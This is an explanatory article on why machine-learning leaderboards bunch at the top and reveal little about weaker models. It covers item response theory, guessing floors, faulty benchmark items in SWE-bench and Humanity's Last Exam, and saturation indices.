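# Saturated and Top-Heavy Machine-Learning Leaderboards, and What They Leave Out About Weaker Models

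## What a leaderboard shows and why it is called top-heavy

A machine-learning leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their score on a shared test, called a benchmark. A benchmark consists of a fixed set of items, which are single questions or tasks, and a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score is normally its average over all the items, so when each answer is marked right or wrong, the score is the percentage of correct answers.

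The practice goes back to the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to the US defence research agency DARPA, which had funded research that came with ambitious promises about machine translation and computer vision but had no good way to judge whether anyone was keeping them. DARPA therefore gave every team the same data and the same concrete problem, then scored their systems on data the teams had not seen.

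The table below is invented. It shows eight models on a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

| Rank | Model | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 191 | 95.5% |
| 2 | B | 190 | 95.0% |
| 3 | C | 189 | 94.5% |
| 4 | D | 162 | 81.0% |
| 5 | E | 125 | 62.5% |
| 6 | F | 76 | 38.0% |
| 7 | G | 52 | 26.0% |
| 8 | H | 49 | 24.5% |

Models A, B and C finish within a point of one another. One question separates A from B, and another 200 questions of the same kind could easily put C on top, so the order of these three means very little. The gaps between D, E and F are 18.5 and 24.5 points, far too wide to be luck. G and H can't be ranked either, because neither does better than random guessing, which gets about 50 of the 200 questions right.

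That guessing score is the floor of the test, the score that very weak models all get. G may be a much better model than H, but nobody could tell from this test. When a model has to write its own answer instead of picking one, the floor is usually zero.

The ceiling, at the other end, is the highest score that the test allows in practice. It is often below 100% because some items are faulty. If the answer key is wrong on 8 of the 200 questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 96%, and A has one question left to gain. It is harder to establish how common such faults are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives rates of invalid questions from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. But the chart labels these rates "Precision@50",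 which normally means the share of bad items among the 50 that a detection method ranks as most suspicious. If that is the meaning here, the 42% comes from questions already suspected of being faulty, and the ceiling of GSM8K is well above 58%.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and nobody can tell them apart. It is stagnant when the best models are just as hard to tell apart but score well below the ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, but admit that it is often hard to apply because few benchmarks have a reliable estimate of their ceiling. They use the highest score any model has reached instead. The distinction still matters because a stagnant benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives, while a saturated one has little left to measure among the best models. A saturated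 benchmark may still have plenty to measure among weaker models. Akhtar and colleagues compare only the best few models on each benchmark, five by default, so a finding of saturation is not evidence about how the other models compare.

### Where the complaint comes from

The term "top-heavy" comes from Santy and Bhattacharya's short paper on machine translation, *A Discussion on Building Practical NLP Leaderboards* (2021). They argued that leaderboards built on a single accuracy measure are of little help to people who deploy translation systems. They added that leaderboards often become "top-heavy and asymptotic around the top", and so do not often reflect the distribution of performance among less capable models. They made this point in one sentence, without data or an example, then recommended that leaderboards let users choose which measures to rank by.

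The sentence has a footnote to the website of Dynabench, a platform on which people write questions meant to fool current models. On its page for the platform, *DynaBench*, Meta says that static benchmarks saturate quickly, are open to overfitting, contain annotators' quirks that models can exploit, and have unclear or imperfect metrics. It does not mention weaker models. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), who introduced the platform in *Dynabench*, were also concerned with the best systems. One of their examples was GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that saturated within a year, although its makers had thought it beyond the methods of the day. The remark about less capable models therefore seems to be Santy and Bhattacharya's own.

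It contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. Scores bunch at the top of the table.
2. The best score improves ever more slowly.
3. The table holds little information about weaker models.

Here, "weaker" means weak relative to the test or to the best current systems. The term covers small models, old models, models still in training, and models from developers with few resources.

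Bunching is easy to find in 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Stanford HAI lists fifteen models between 87.0% and 91.2%. Models have also bunched together on LM Arena, which has no maximum score. People there compare two anonymous answers and vote, and the platform turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, measured how far the leader was ahead of the models in 10th, 20th and 50th place. Between July 2024 and September 2026, those gaps shrank by 53%, 61% and 66%. Some of this would happen in any growing table, since each strong newcomer pushes a weaker model out of tenth or fiftieth place. The number of separate developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold over the same period, so the bunching is not just the result of a few companies releasing many variants.

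One exception is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can operate external software. The scores of the top fifteen models in Stanford HAI's list span about 21 percentage points.

A curve is "asymptotic" if it gets ever closer to a line without reaching it. The best score on any test with a maximum must eventually slow in roughly this way. On MNIST, in which a model identifies the handwritten digit in a small image, Freiesleben and Zezulka put current methods at about 99.87%, which leaves 0.13 points for all future progress. But the best score can rise very fast before that stage. Stanford HAI reports a gain of 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test built to be hard for AI, and a rise from roughly 12% to 66.3% on OSWorld, which sets tasks on a real computer. The slowing comes late in a test's use, and a flat curve just below the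 maximum score is no evidence that the models themselves have stopped improving.

Crowding at the top of a leaderboard doesn't imply ignorance about weaker models, although Santy and Bhattacharya suggest it does by linking their claim about weaker models to the other two with the words "meaning that". In the invented table, the crowding spoils only the comparison of A, B and C, and a reader can still learn a lot about D, E and F. The problem is with weaker models that score at the floor, as G and H do, and with those missing from the table.

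Both problems occur in practice. Kiela and colleagues mention ANLI, a test that annotators wrote to fool strong models. GPT-3, then a very large model, scored barely above guessing on it when given only a few examples, so a much weaker model had almost no room to score lower. The MMLU-Pro list in the AI Index stops at fifteenth place, with a score of 87%, so it doesn't show how a model small enough for a laptop would do.

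### Two meanings of "distribution"

Within a few lines, Santy and Bhattacharya used the word "distribution" for two different things that a leaderboard can hide. The first is the spread of one model's results over several tasks and languages, where an average can hide that a few tasks or languages largely determine the total. The second, in the sentence about top-heaviness, is how performance varies among the less capable models.

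The invented table shows how scores vary across its eight models, but not which items each model answered correctly. Model F, with 76 correct answers, could have known about 35 of the answers and guessed the other 165. Those 35 might be the easiest questions in the test or all the questions on one subject, and F's row would look the same either way. The difference would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted a model for that subject.

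*Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument with real data. It plots the spread of MMLU scores across 66 models from before November 2023 and observes that average accuracy keeps rising. It argues that no one can tell from the totals alone whether the models have become more capable, the questions have become too easy, or the test has leaked into the training data. Settling that requires the results on each item. Adding more rows to a leaderboard would not be enough, because it would only add more totals.

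### Who needs results for weaker models

Many people care about the model in sixth place, including those who have to choose a small or cheap one. Santy and Bhattacharya's example is translation on a mobile phone, where memory is limited and the model's size and energy use matter as well as its quality. Such users have to filter and re-test the models themselves. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) describes the mismatch in economic terms. Practitioners benefit from any gain in accuracy, but on a leaderboard a gain counts only if it raises the model's rank, so there is no reward for building a lightweight model that is about 85% accurate when larger ones already score higher. Santy and Bhattacharya point to ALBERT, a language model designed to be small and efficient, whose makers also released a much larger version to compete on the leaderboard.

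Demand for small models is high, at least as measured by downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models, which anyone can download and run, and found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about 75% of downloads. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, likewise found that the median downloaded model in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, although the mean reached 20 billion.

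However, downloads are only a rough guide to use. Lambert and Brand warn that automated pipelines fetch small models repeatedly, while a company that installs a large model on its own machines may count as a single download. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, gives a different picture. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 Arena points of the leader handled 70% of the OpenRouter text that the researchers could match to a rating, and models further down handled the other 30%.

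Developers of very large models need results for weak ones too. A full training run costs too much to repeat for every choice of training data, so developers first train small, weak models to compare the choices. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) describes this as routine at frontier AI companies. For *DataDecide* (2025), researchers trained models of several sizes on 25 datasets and checked whether the small models predicted which datasets would work better for the larger ones. The ranking of datasets at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two datasets at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of comparisons.

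This only works if the benchmark can separate the small models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) cites earlier work on benchmarks where models beat chance only after training with a lot of computing power. On such a benchmark, a small trial model scores near chance whichever dataset it was trained on. But a near-chance percentage of correct answers may hide useful information. In the experiments of *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), small models did no better than guessing on HellaSwag and COPA, two tests of everyday reasoning. Yet their losses, a finer measure based on the probabilities a model assigns, correlated strongly with those of large models.

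Researchers who study long-run trends also need old and cheap models measured on the same tests as new ones. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that across five benchmarks, the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. The calculation depends on finding the cheapest model that reaches a given score at each date, and that model may be far from first place.

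*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the work, includes an extreme case. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. That is about 750 times cheaper, a much steeper price drop than average. A list of record scores would have left out Luna's result because o3 had already reached the same score.

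## Why scores flatten at both ends of a test

Scores bunch near the top and near the bottom of a test for the same mathematical reason. Item response theory, a statistical theory that grew up around exams for people, places models and items on a single scale. A model's position on it is the model's ability, and an item's position is the item's difficulty. In the simplest version, the chance p of a correct answer depends only on the distance between the two:

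p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has an even chance of answering correctly. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e (about 2.718), so the odds go from 1:1 to 2.7:1, then to 7.4:1, and so on without limit. The chance of a correct answer can't exceed 100%, so its curve has to bend. On a graph, the curve looks like a stretched S, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

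Suppose a benchmark's items are all equally difficult and require written answers, so that guessing earns nothing. A model's expected score is then p, its probability of answering an item correctly. Five models with abilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units above the difficulty would score about 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Each one-unit step in ability adds less to the score than the one before, with gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 points. A developer whose models improved at a steady rate would therefore still see their scores level off.

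Below the difficulty, the same steps down give scores of 27%, 12%, 5% and 2%. A developer whose models started there would see hardly any progress at first and then a sudden rise, even though the models were again improving steadily.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, which makes the S-shaped curve wider and shallower. Epoch AI fits a curve of this shape to each benchmark in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability. It warns that near 0% and 100%, models with a wide range of abilities get similar scores. For its single-field indices, such as the one for mathematics, it therefore requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks. On the simple curve above, those scores correspond to abilities 2.9 units below and above the difficulty.

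### How much one answer can reveal

A flat curve would do no harm if luck shrank as fast as the gaps between models. The typical size of the luck in a score is its standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items on the test. Akhtar and colleagues start from the same formula when they measure saturation. The standard error does shrink towards both ends from its peak at 50%, because a model that gets nearly everything right or wrong has little room for luck.

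Near either end of a test, the expected gap between two models' scores shrinks faster than the random error in that gap. Suppose two models differ by 0.2 units of ability and each answers 800 items. If both score around 50%, the expected gap is 5 points and its standard error is 2.5 points, so the better model will usually come out ahead. If both score around 98%, the expected gap is 14 times smaller, at 0.35 points, but the standard error is less than four times smaller, at about 0.66 points. For the gap to be twice the standard error again, the test would need about 11,300 items, or 14 times as many.

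If a model has probability p of answering an item correctly, the S-curve relating its ability to p has slope p(1−p). A small difference in ability therefore produces a gap in expected score proportional to p(1−p), while the random variation in the score is proportional only to the square root of p(1−p). Statisticians call p(1−p) the item's information about the model's ability. It is 0.25 when the model has an even chance of answering correctly and 0.018 when the chance is about 98%. A test's information is the sum over its items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of that sum.

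An item is therefore most useful when it is neither easy nor hard for the model being tested. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) illustrated this with HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by simulating a training run in which a model's ability rose steadily over 50 checkpoints. Very easy items were the most informative at the start of the run, and very difficult ones were the most informative at the end.

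### Guessing makes the floor worse

So far the two ends of the test mirror each other. Multiple choice breaks the symmetry. With a 25% chance of guessing right on a four-option question, the chance of a correct answer becomes

P = 0.25 + 0.75p

where p is still the chance from the S-curve, which now stands for knowing the answer. The table gives the expected score and the information per item for both kinds of test.

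| Ability minus difficulty | Score, written answers | Information | Score, four options | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 26.3% | 0.001 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.045 | 28.6% | 0.006 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 0.105 | 33.9% | 0.028 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 0.197 | 45.2% | 0.088 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.250 | 62.5% | 0.150 |
| +1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 79.8% | 0.135 |
| +2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 91.1% | 0.076 |
| +3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 96.4% | 0.033 |
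| +4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 98.7% | 0.013 |

For a model two units below the item difficulty, guessing cuts the information from 0.105 to 0.028. For a model two units above, guessing cuts it only to 0.076. The weaker model gets 34% of the items right, 12% without guessing and 22% by guessing, so a correct answer is weak evidence of its ability. The stronger model gets 91% right, 88% without guessing, so nearly all its correct answers reflect ability. At four units, there is about 15 times as much information above the difficulty as below it.

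The general formula comes from a rule that holds for any item marked right or wrong: the information is the square of the curve's slope divided by P(1−P), the variance of the result. A steeper slope makes a difference in ability easier to see, and a larger variance makes it harder. If c is the chance of guessing correctly, then P = c + (1−c)p, and the rule works out to

information = a² × p(1−p) × (1−c) × p/P

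The factor a is the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and is set to 1 in the examples here. The term p(1−p) is the information without guessing. The term (1−c) is the part of the score range above the guessing score, which is 75 points on a four-option test. The last term, p/P, is the share of correct answers that the model knew rather than guessed. Only this term distinguishes strong models from weak ones, because it is close to 1 for strong models and close to 0 for weak ones.

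On a multiple-choice test, two models below the test's difficulty are harder to tell apart than two models equally far above it. The formula assumes that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer. Real models may favor a plausible wrong option, which can push a score below 25% and makes low scores even harder to interpret.

Requiring written answers removes the guessing, but scores still flatten. Giving no credit for partly correct work can itself create a floor.

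### Faulty items lower the ceiling

The S-curve rises towards 100%, but faulty items can make scores flatten well short of it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a ceiling in detail. In each task of this benchmark, a model receives a real problem report from an open-source Python project and changes the code without seeing the tests that will check its work. It succeeds only if every test passes. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an earlier version. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

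The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the article appeared in February 2026. To find out whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures, OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82.

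In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a solution that fixed the problem but used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had left out. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other bugs, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

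The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that were hard for o3, so it greatly overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. If all 82 tasks, 16% of the benchmark's 500, were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%, three points above the best score at the time.

Models can exceed that ceiling, however, because a model can pass a flawed test if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not ask for, and it knew roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the entire gain of the previous six months. Near such a ceiling, a model's rank may depend more on what was in its training data than on how well it programs. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on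 the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An AI-assisted review judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers counted 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

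If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. Some of the faults must therefore let models pass, and the audit found that incomplete solutions could pass some tests because they covered too little of the requested feature. An error rate alone is not enough to locate a test's ceiling, because some faulty items lower scores, others raise them, and a few may do either depending on the model.

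Mathematics benchmarks also have faults, even when experts write the problems. FrontierMath problems typically take a researcher in the field several hours or more. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Hard benchmarks are especially prone to such faults, partly because of how their makers choose the items. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, built from questions by nearly 1,000 experts. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, describes a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the exam early that year, reported a best score of 8%.

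The organisers wanted questions that existing models could not answer, so they discarded any question with an exact written answer if a model got it right. But a question with a wrong answer key nearly always passes this filter, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and models can solve 90% of the sound ones. A filter that removes the questions models solve will keep all 5 faulty questions but only 9 or 10 of the 95 sound ones, so about a third of the finished exam is faulty. That share rises as the models used for filtering improve.

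Audits have found many errors, but their estimates differ. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, combined human and AI review and concluded that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The Decoder adds that when the exam was built, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Scale AI ran its own checks and put the error rate at 18%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible answers. The reviewers selected text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the rate may not hold for the rest of the exam.

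The broadest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. It confirmed 668 as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 27% confirmed may understate how much of the exam was usable, because some repairs dealt with notation or with the explanation that accompanies an answer, and these need not change whether a model scores the point. The uncertain questions include cases where the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

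Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. The faults had been holding scores down, but some of the gain could come from the method, since Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models to help find suspicious questions and propose repairs. Moving an answer key towards the answers models tend to give will raise their scores even if those answers are wrong. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but does not remove it.

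The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a cleaned and refined version with 1,000 questions, half of them on reasoning and half on knowledge. The latest results are far from the 8% of early 2025:

- On 2,158 text-only questions from the original exam, the best score listed by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, was 55.5% in August 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved it.
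- Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026).
- Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam when it could use tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

These three figures don't form a trend. Artificial Analysis gives models no tools on HLE-Diamond and includes 272 questions with images, and it warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. But the rise since early 2025 is much too large to be explained by such differences or by a few points from repairs.

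How much scores can still rise depends on how many questions are faulty and whether a model can pass them anyway. If Scale AI's estimate that 18% are faulty applied to the whole original exam, and no model could pass those questions, the ceiling would be 82%, and Fable 5.2 would be within 8 points of it. A chart that runs to 100% would make the remaining gap look more than three times as large.

### What a harder test does to weaker models

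When a benchmark saturates, the usual remedy is a harder benchmark. Strong models then move from the flat top of the S-curve back to its steep middle, where gaps between them are visible again, but models that were in the middle drop to the flat bottom.

When Humanity's Last Exam came out, the best model scored 8%, so all the other scores had to fit between 0% and 8%. According to Scale Labs, 24% of the questions are multiple choice, so if each had five options, blind guessing alone would earn nearly 5%. The exam has since become much more informative about the best models, because their scores have risen into the middle of the curve, but it is no better at ranking a new model that is only as good as the models of early 2025.

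FrontierMath started even lower. Epoch AI reported at its launch that models solved under 2% of the problems. In the newer *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, the equivalent of two problems, so a weaker model could only score one problem or zero. Such a benchmark is useful for finding out whether AI can solve open problems, but it is a poor way to compare most of the models in use.

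Raising the difficulty can also remove a test that still works for weaker models. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science exam, from its overall index in September 2026 because the best models had saturated it. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheap model whose costs Roodman and Bye tracked, scores about 75% on it. On a test of four-option questions of equal difficulty, a model with that score would know two thirds of the answers, and each item would carry 0.148 of information about it, close to the maximum of 0.155 for such an item. The exam was therefore still nearly as informative as it could be about models like Luna when it was dropped.

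Sometimes the harder test is just the old one without its easy items. Artificial Analysis uses 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt v2, a science benchmark, after removing the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If two strong models solve all 30 easy problems, and 20 and 24 of the harder ones, they score 71% and 77% on the full set and 50% and 60% on the hard subset. The gap looks wider, but it comes from the same four problems, so the comparison is no more reliable. The shorter test costs less to run, but it adds no information about strong models and loses nearly all the information about weak ones. A model that solves ten easy problems and no hard ones falls from 14% to zero, the same score as a model that can't solve any.

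On an easy test, the strongest models' scores bunch near the top. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. A stricter scoring rule, which required success across repeated attempts and closely related prompts, made the test harder without making the questions harder. Under that rule, the same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, and one of the less capable models fell to 18.6%.

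A benchmark could instead include items of every difficulty. This works, but many of the items are then far too easy or too hard for any given model. Suppose a test has 200 written-answer items, all with a difficulty of 0. They give 50 units of information about a model with an ability of 0, but only 3.5 about a model with an ability of −4 or 4. If the same 200 items are spread evenly over difficulties of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, they give 20 units about the model in the middle and 15 about each model at the ends. The test would need about 500 items spread this way to give 50 units about the middle model again.

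A test with a narrow range of difficulty can't cover models of very different ability, and a broad test needs many more items to measure any one model as well as a narrow test suited to it would. Each model can answer fewer items if it gets only those near its own level, which is the approach Hofmann and colleagues take.

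## How saturation is measured and how common it is

One way to look for saturation is to track a benchmark's best score over time. If the score rises and then levels off, the benchmark may have reached its ceiling. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using results from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published scores.

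Researchers in one study plotted curves of the best score on each benchmark over time and kept those with at least five points spread over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since a benchmark with several scoring measures can have several curves. They then sorted the curves into three groups using a self-organising map, a kind of neural network that places similar shapes near each other.

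| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat stretch, then a late jump | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues give three possible reasons for a flat curve: the test has no room left for improvement, the methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest and stopped reporting results. The 35% figure therefore doesn't show how many benchmarks had hit a ceiling. Researchers may have lost interest in many of them. Only 51% of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more different dates, and a few popular datasets attracted much of the work. Among the language datasets that first appeared in 2018 results, the top 22% featured in as many papers as the rest combined.

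The shape of a curve does not reveal which reason applies. To compare progress across benchmarks, the study expressed each new record as a share of the total gain between the first and last results:

r = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

Suppose the best score on one benchmark goes from 40% to 58% to 60%, and on another from 40% to 94% to 100%. Both get r values of 0.9 and 0.1, even though the first score could still rise by 40 points and the second can't rise any further. Researchers may have just stopped working on the first benchmark.

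A flat curve is often temporary. Of the 619 curves in the two groups with a long flat stretch, 241 (39%) were flat first and jumped later, and anyone who looked too early could have taken those for saturated. The selection rule may also have excluded some truly saturated benchmarks, because a benchmark that models mastered in two or three big steps has too few records to qualify.

### An index built on the top five scores

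Akhtar and colleagues, whose distinction between saturation and stagnation appeared earlier, use a snapshot of the leaderboard instead of its history. They check whether the leading models are too close together for a test of that size to separate them. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take the five best scores, written as fractions. Call the best s₁ and the fifth-best s₅.
2. Replace the number of items, n, with a smaller "effective" number, √n.
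3. Work out the standard error of the gap between the two scores: SE = √( s₁(1−s₁)/√n + s₅(1−s₅)/√n ).
4. Divide the gap by its standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
5. Convert the result to an index between 0 and 1: index = e^(−R²).

If all five scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues label values below 0.01 very low saturation, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or more very high.

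Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test of 1,000 items. The effective size is √1,000, or about 31.6. The standard error of the gap is then √((0.09 + 0.1056)/31.6), which is 0.079, or 7.9 points. The 2-point gap is a quarter of that, so R is 0.25 and the index is 0.94, which is very high saturation.

With all 1,000 items in the formula instead of 32, the standard error drops to 1.4 points and R rises to 1.43. The index is now 0.13, so the same two scores on the same test count as low saturation.

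The study uses √n because its benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full sizes, the largest benchmarks would have such small standard errors that almost any gap would look decisive. The exponent of 0.5 is a compromise between 1, which uses the full size, and 0, which ignores size. Some extra allowance for noise is reasonable, since leaderboards differ in their prompts and scoring rules, and the standard formula covers only the random variation from which items are on the test. But there is no reason this extra noise should make a test of 1,000 items as imprecise as one of 32.

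The choice has a large effect. The table gives the five worked cases from the study, and the last column shows the results of the same formula at full test size. MATH-500 consists of mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench of programming problems, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions. LiveBench is a regularly updated mixed test.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index with √n | Index with full size |
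|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues tested how sensitive the index is to changes in its formula, using all 60 of their benchmarks. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely changed between the √n and full-size versions, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label. When the formula ignored size, 23% kept their label, and when it used the top three scores instead of the top five, 48% did. They report that most of the changes were to a neighbouring label, but in the table above, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and TruthfulQA all move by two or three labels. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks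 than for declaring any one saturated.

The labels also fit poorly with the study's own rule for telling models apart, which treats the top models as statistically alike if R is 1.96 or less (an index of about 0.02 or more). For Humanity's Last Exam, R is 1.23, so its top five models count as alike, yet the study describes the exam as having strong discriminative power. If the formula uses all 2,500 questions, R is 8.7 and the description is right. For TruthfulQA, the study reports that the 6.7-point spread exceeds the uncertainty, but its table gives a standard error of 8.6 points.

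The formula also has no term for the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench gets 0.99 although its top scores are about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe it as a case of stagnation.

### Which benchmarks are saturated

To choose their 60 benchmarks, the researchers started from 61 model reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards, mostly ones that appeared in at least five reports, and added others to cover more languages and formats. The sample therefore leans towards widely used tests.

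Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Nearly half were therefore saturated or stagnant at the top, though the index doesn't distinguish between the two. Because the index depends on √n, a larger effective size lowers it for every benchmark. Using the full size would therefore reduce the count, removing at least MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench. The count also reflects an earlier period, since the study's examples use scores from models such as o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which much stronger models have since replaced.

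Akhtar and colleagues stress age as a cause of saturation, but the trend with age alone is weak. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle one and 0.60 for the oldest, an increase that was not statistically significant. Stronger support comes from a regression that predicts the index from all of a benchmark's recorded properties at once, in which age and test size had the most consistent effects. The regression accounts for 88% of the variation, but a high figure is easier to reach with many predictors and only 60 benchmarks.

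The effect of test size is partly built in, because the formula for the index includes n. With scores of 90% and 88%, the index is 0.98 on a test of 100 items, 0.94 on 1,000 and 0.52 on 100,000. Bigger tests do separate close models better, but the index would correlate with test size even if the models' scores were unrelated to test size.

Popularity had no clear independent effect. Benchmarks with more citations tended to be more saturated, but the correlation after controlling for age was 0.22 and not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Age also explained most of the apparent advantage of multilingual benchmarks, which averaged 33 months old, compared with 49 months for English-only ones.

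Tests written by experts resisted saturation somewhat better than those written by crowdworkers, even at similar ages. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as one that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. But in later conference slides, they use its first version as an example of stagnation that ended when new kinds of models arrived. Its successors may not stay unsaturated for long either. OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

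The study found no sign that open-ended answers help prevent saturation. The 31 benchmarks that required them were similar in age and saturation to the 28 that offered fixed options. The formula may miss one difference, however, because it uses only the top of the table, and the main drawback of multiple choice affects weak models.

It also found no sign that private test sets, whose makers keep the questions secret so that developers can't train on them, protect against saturation. Akhtar and colleagues treat this as refuting the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks are saturated, four chosen at random will all be unsaturated about one time in 16. So even if all four private benchmarks had escaped saturation, luck would have been a plausible explanation, and the study leaves open whether secrecy helps.

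### A tie well below 100%

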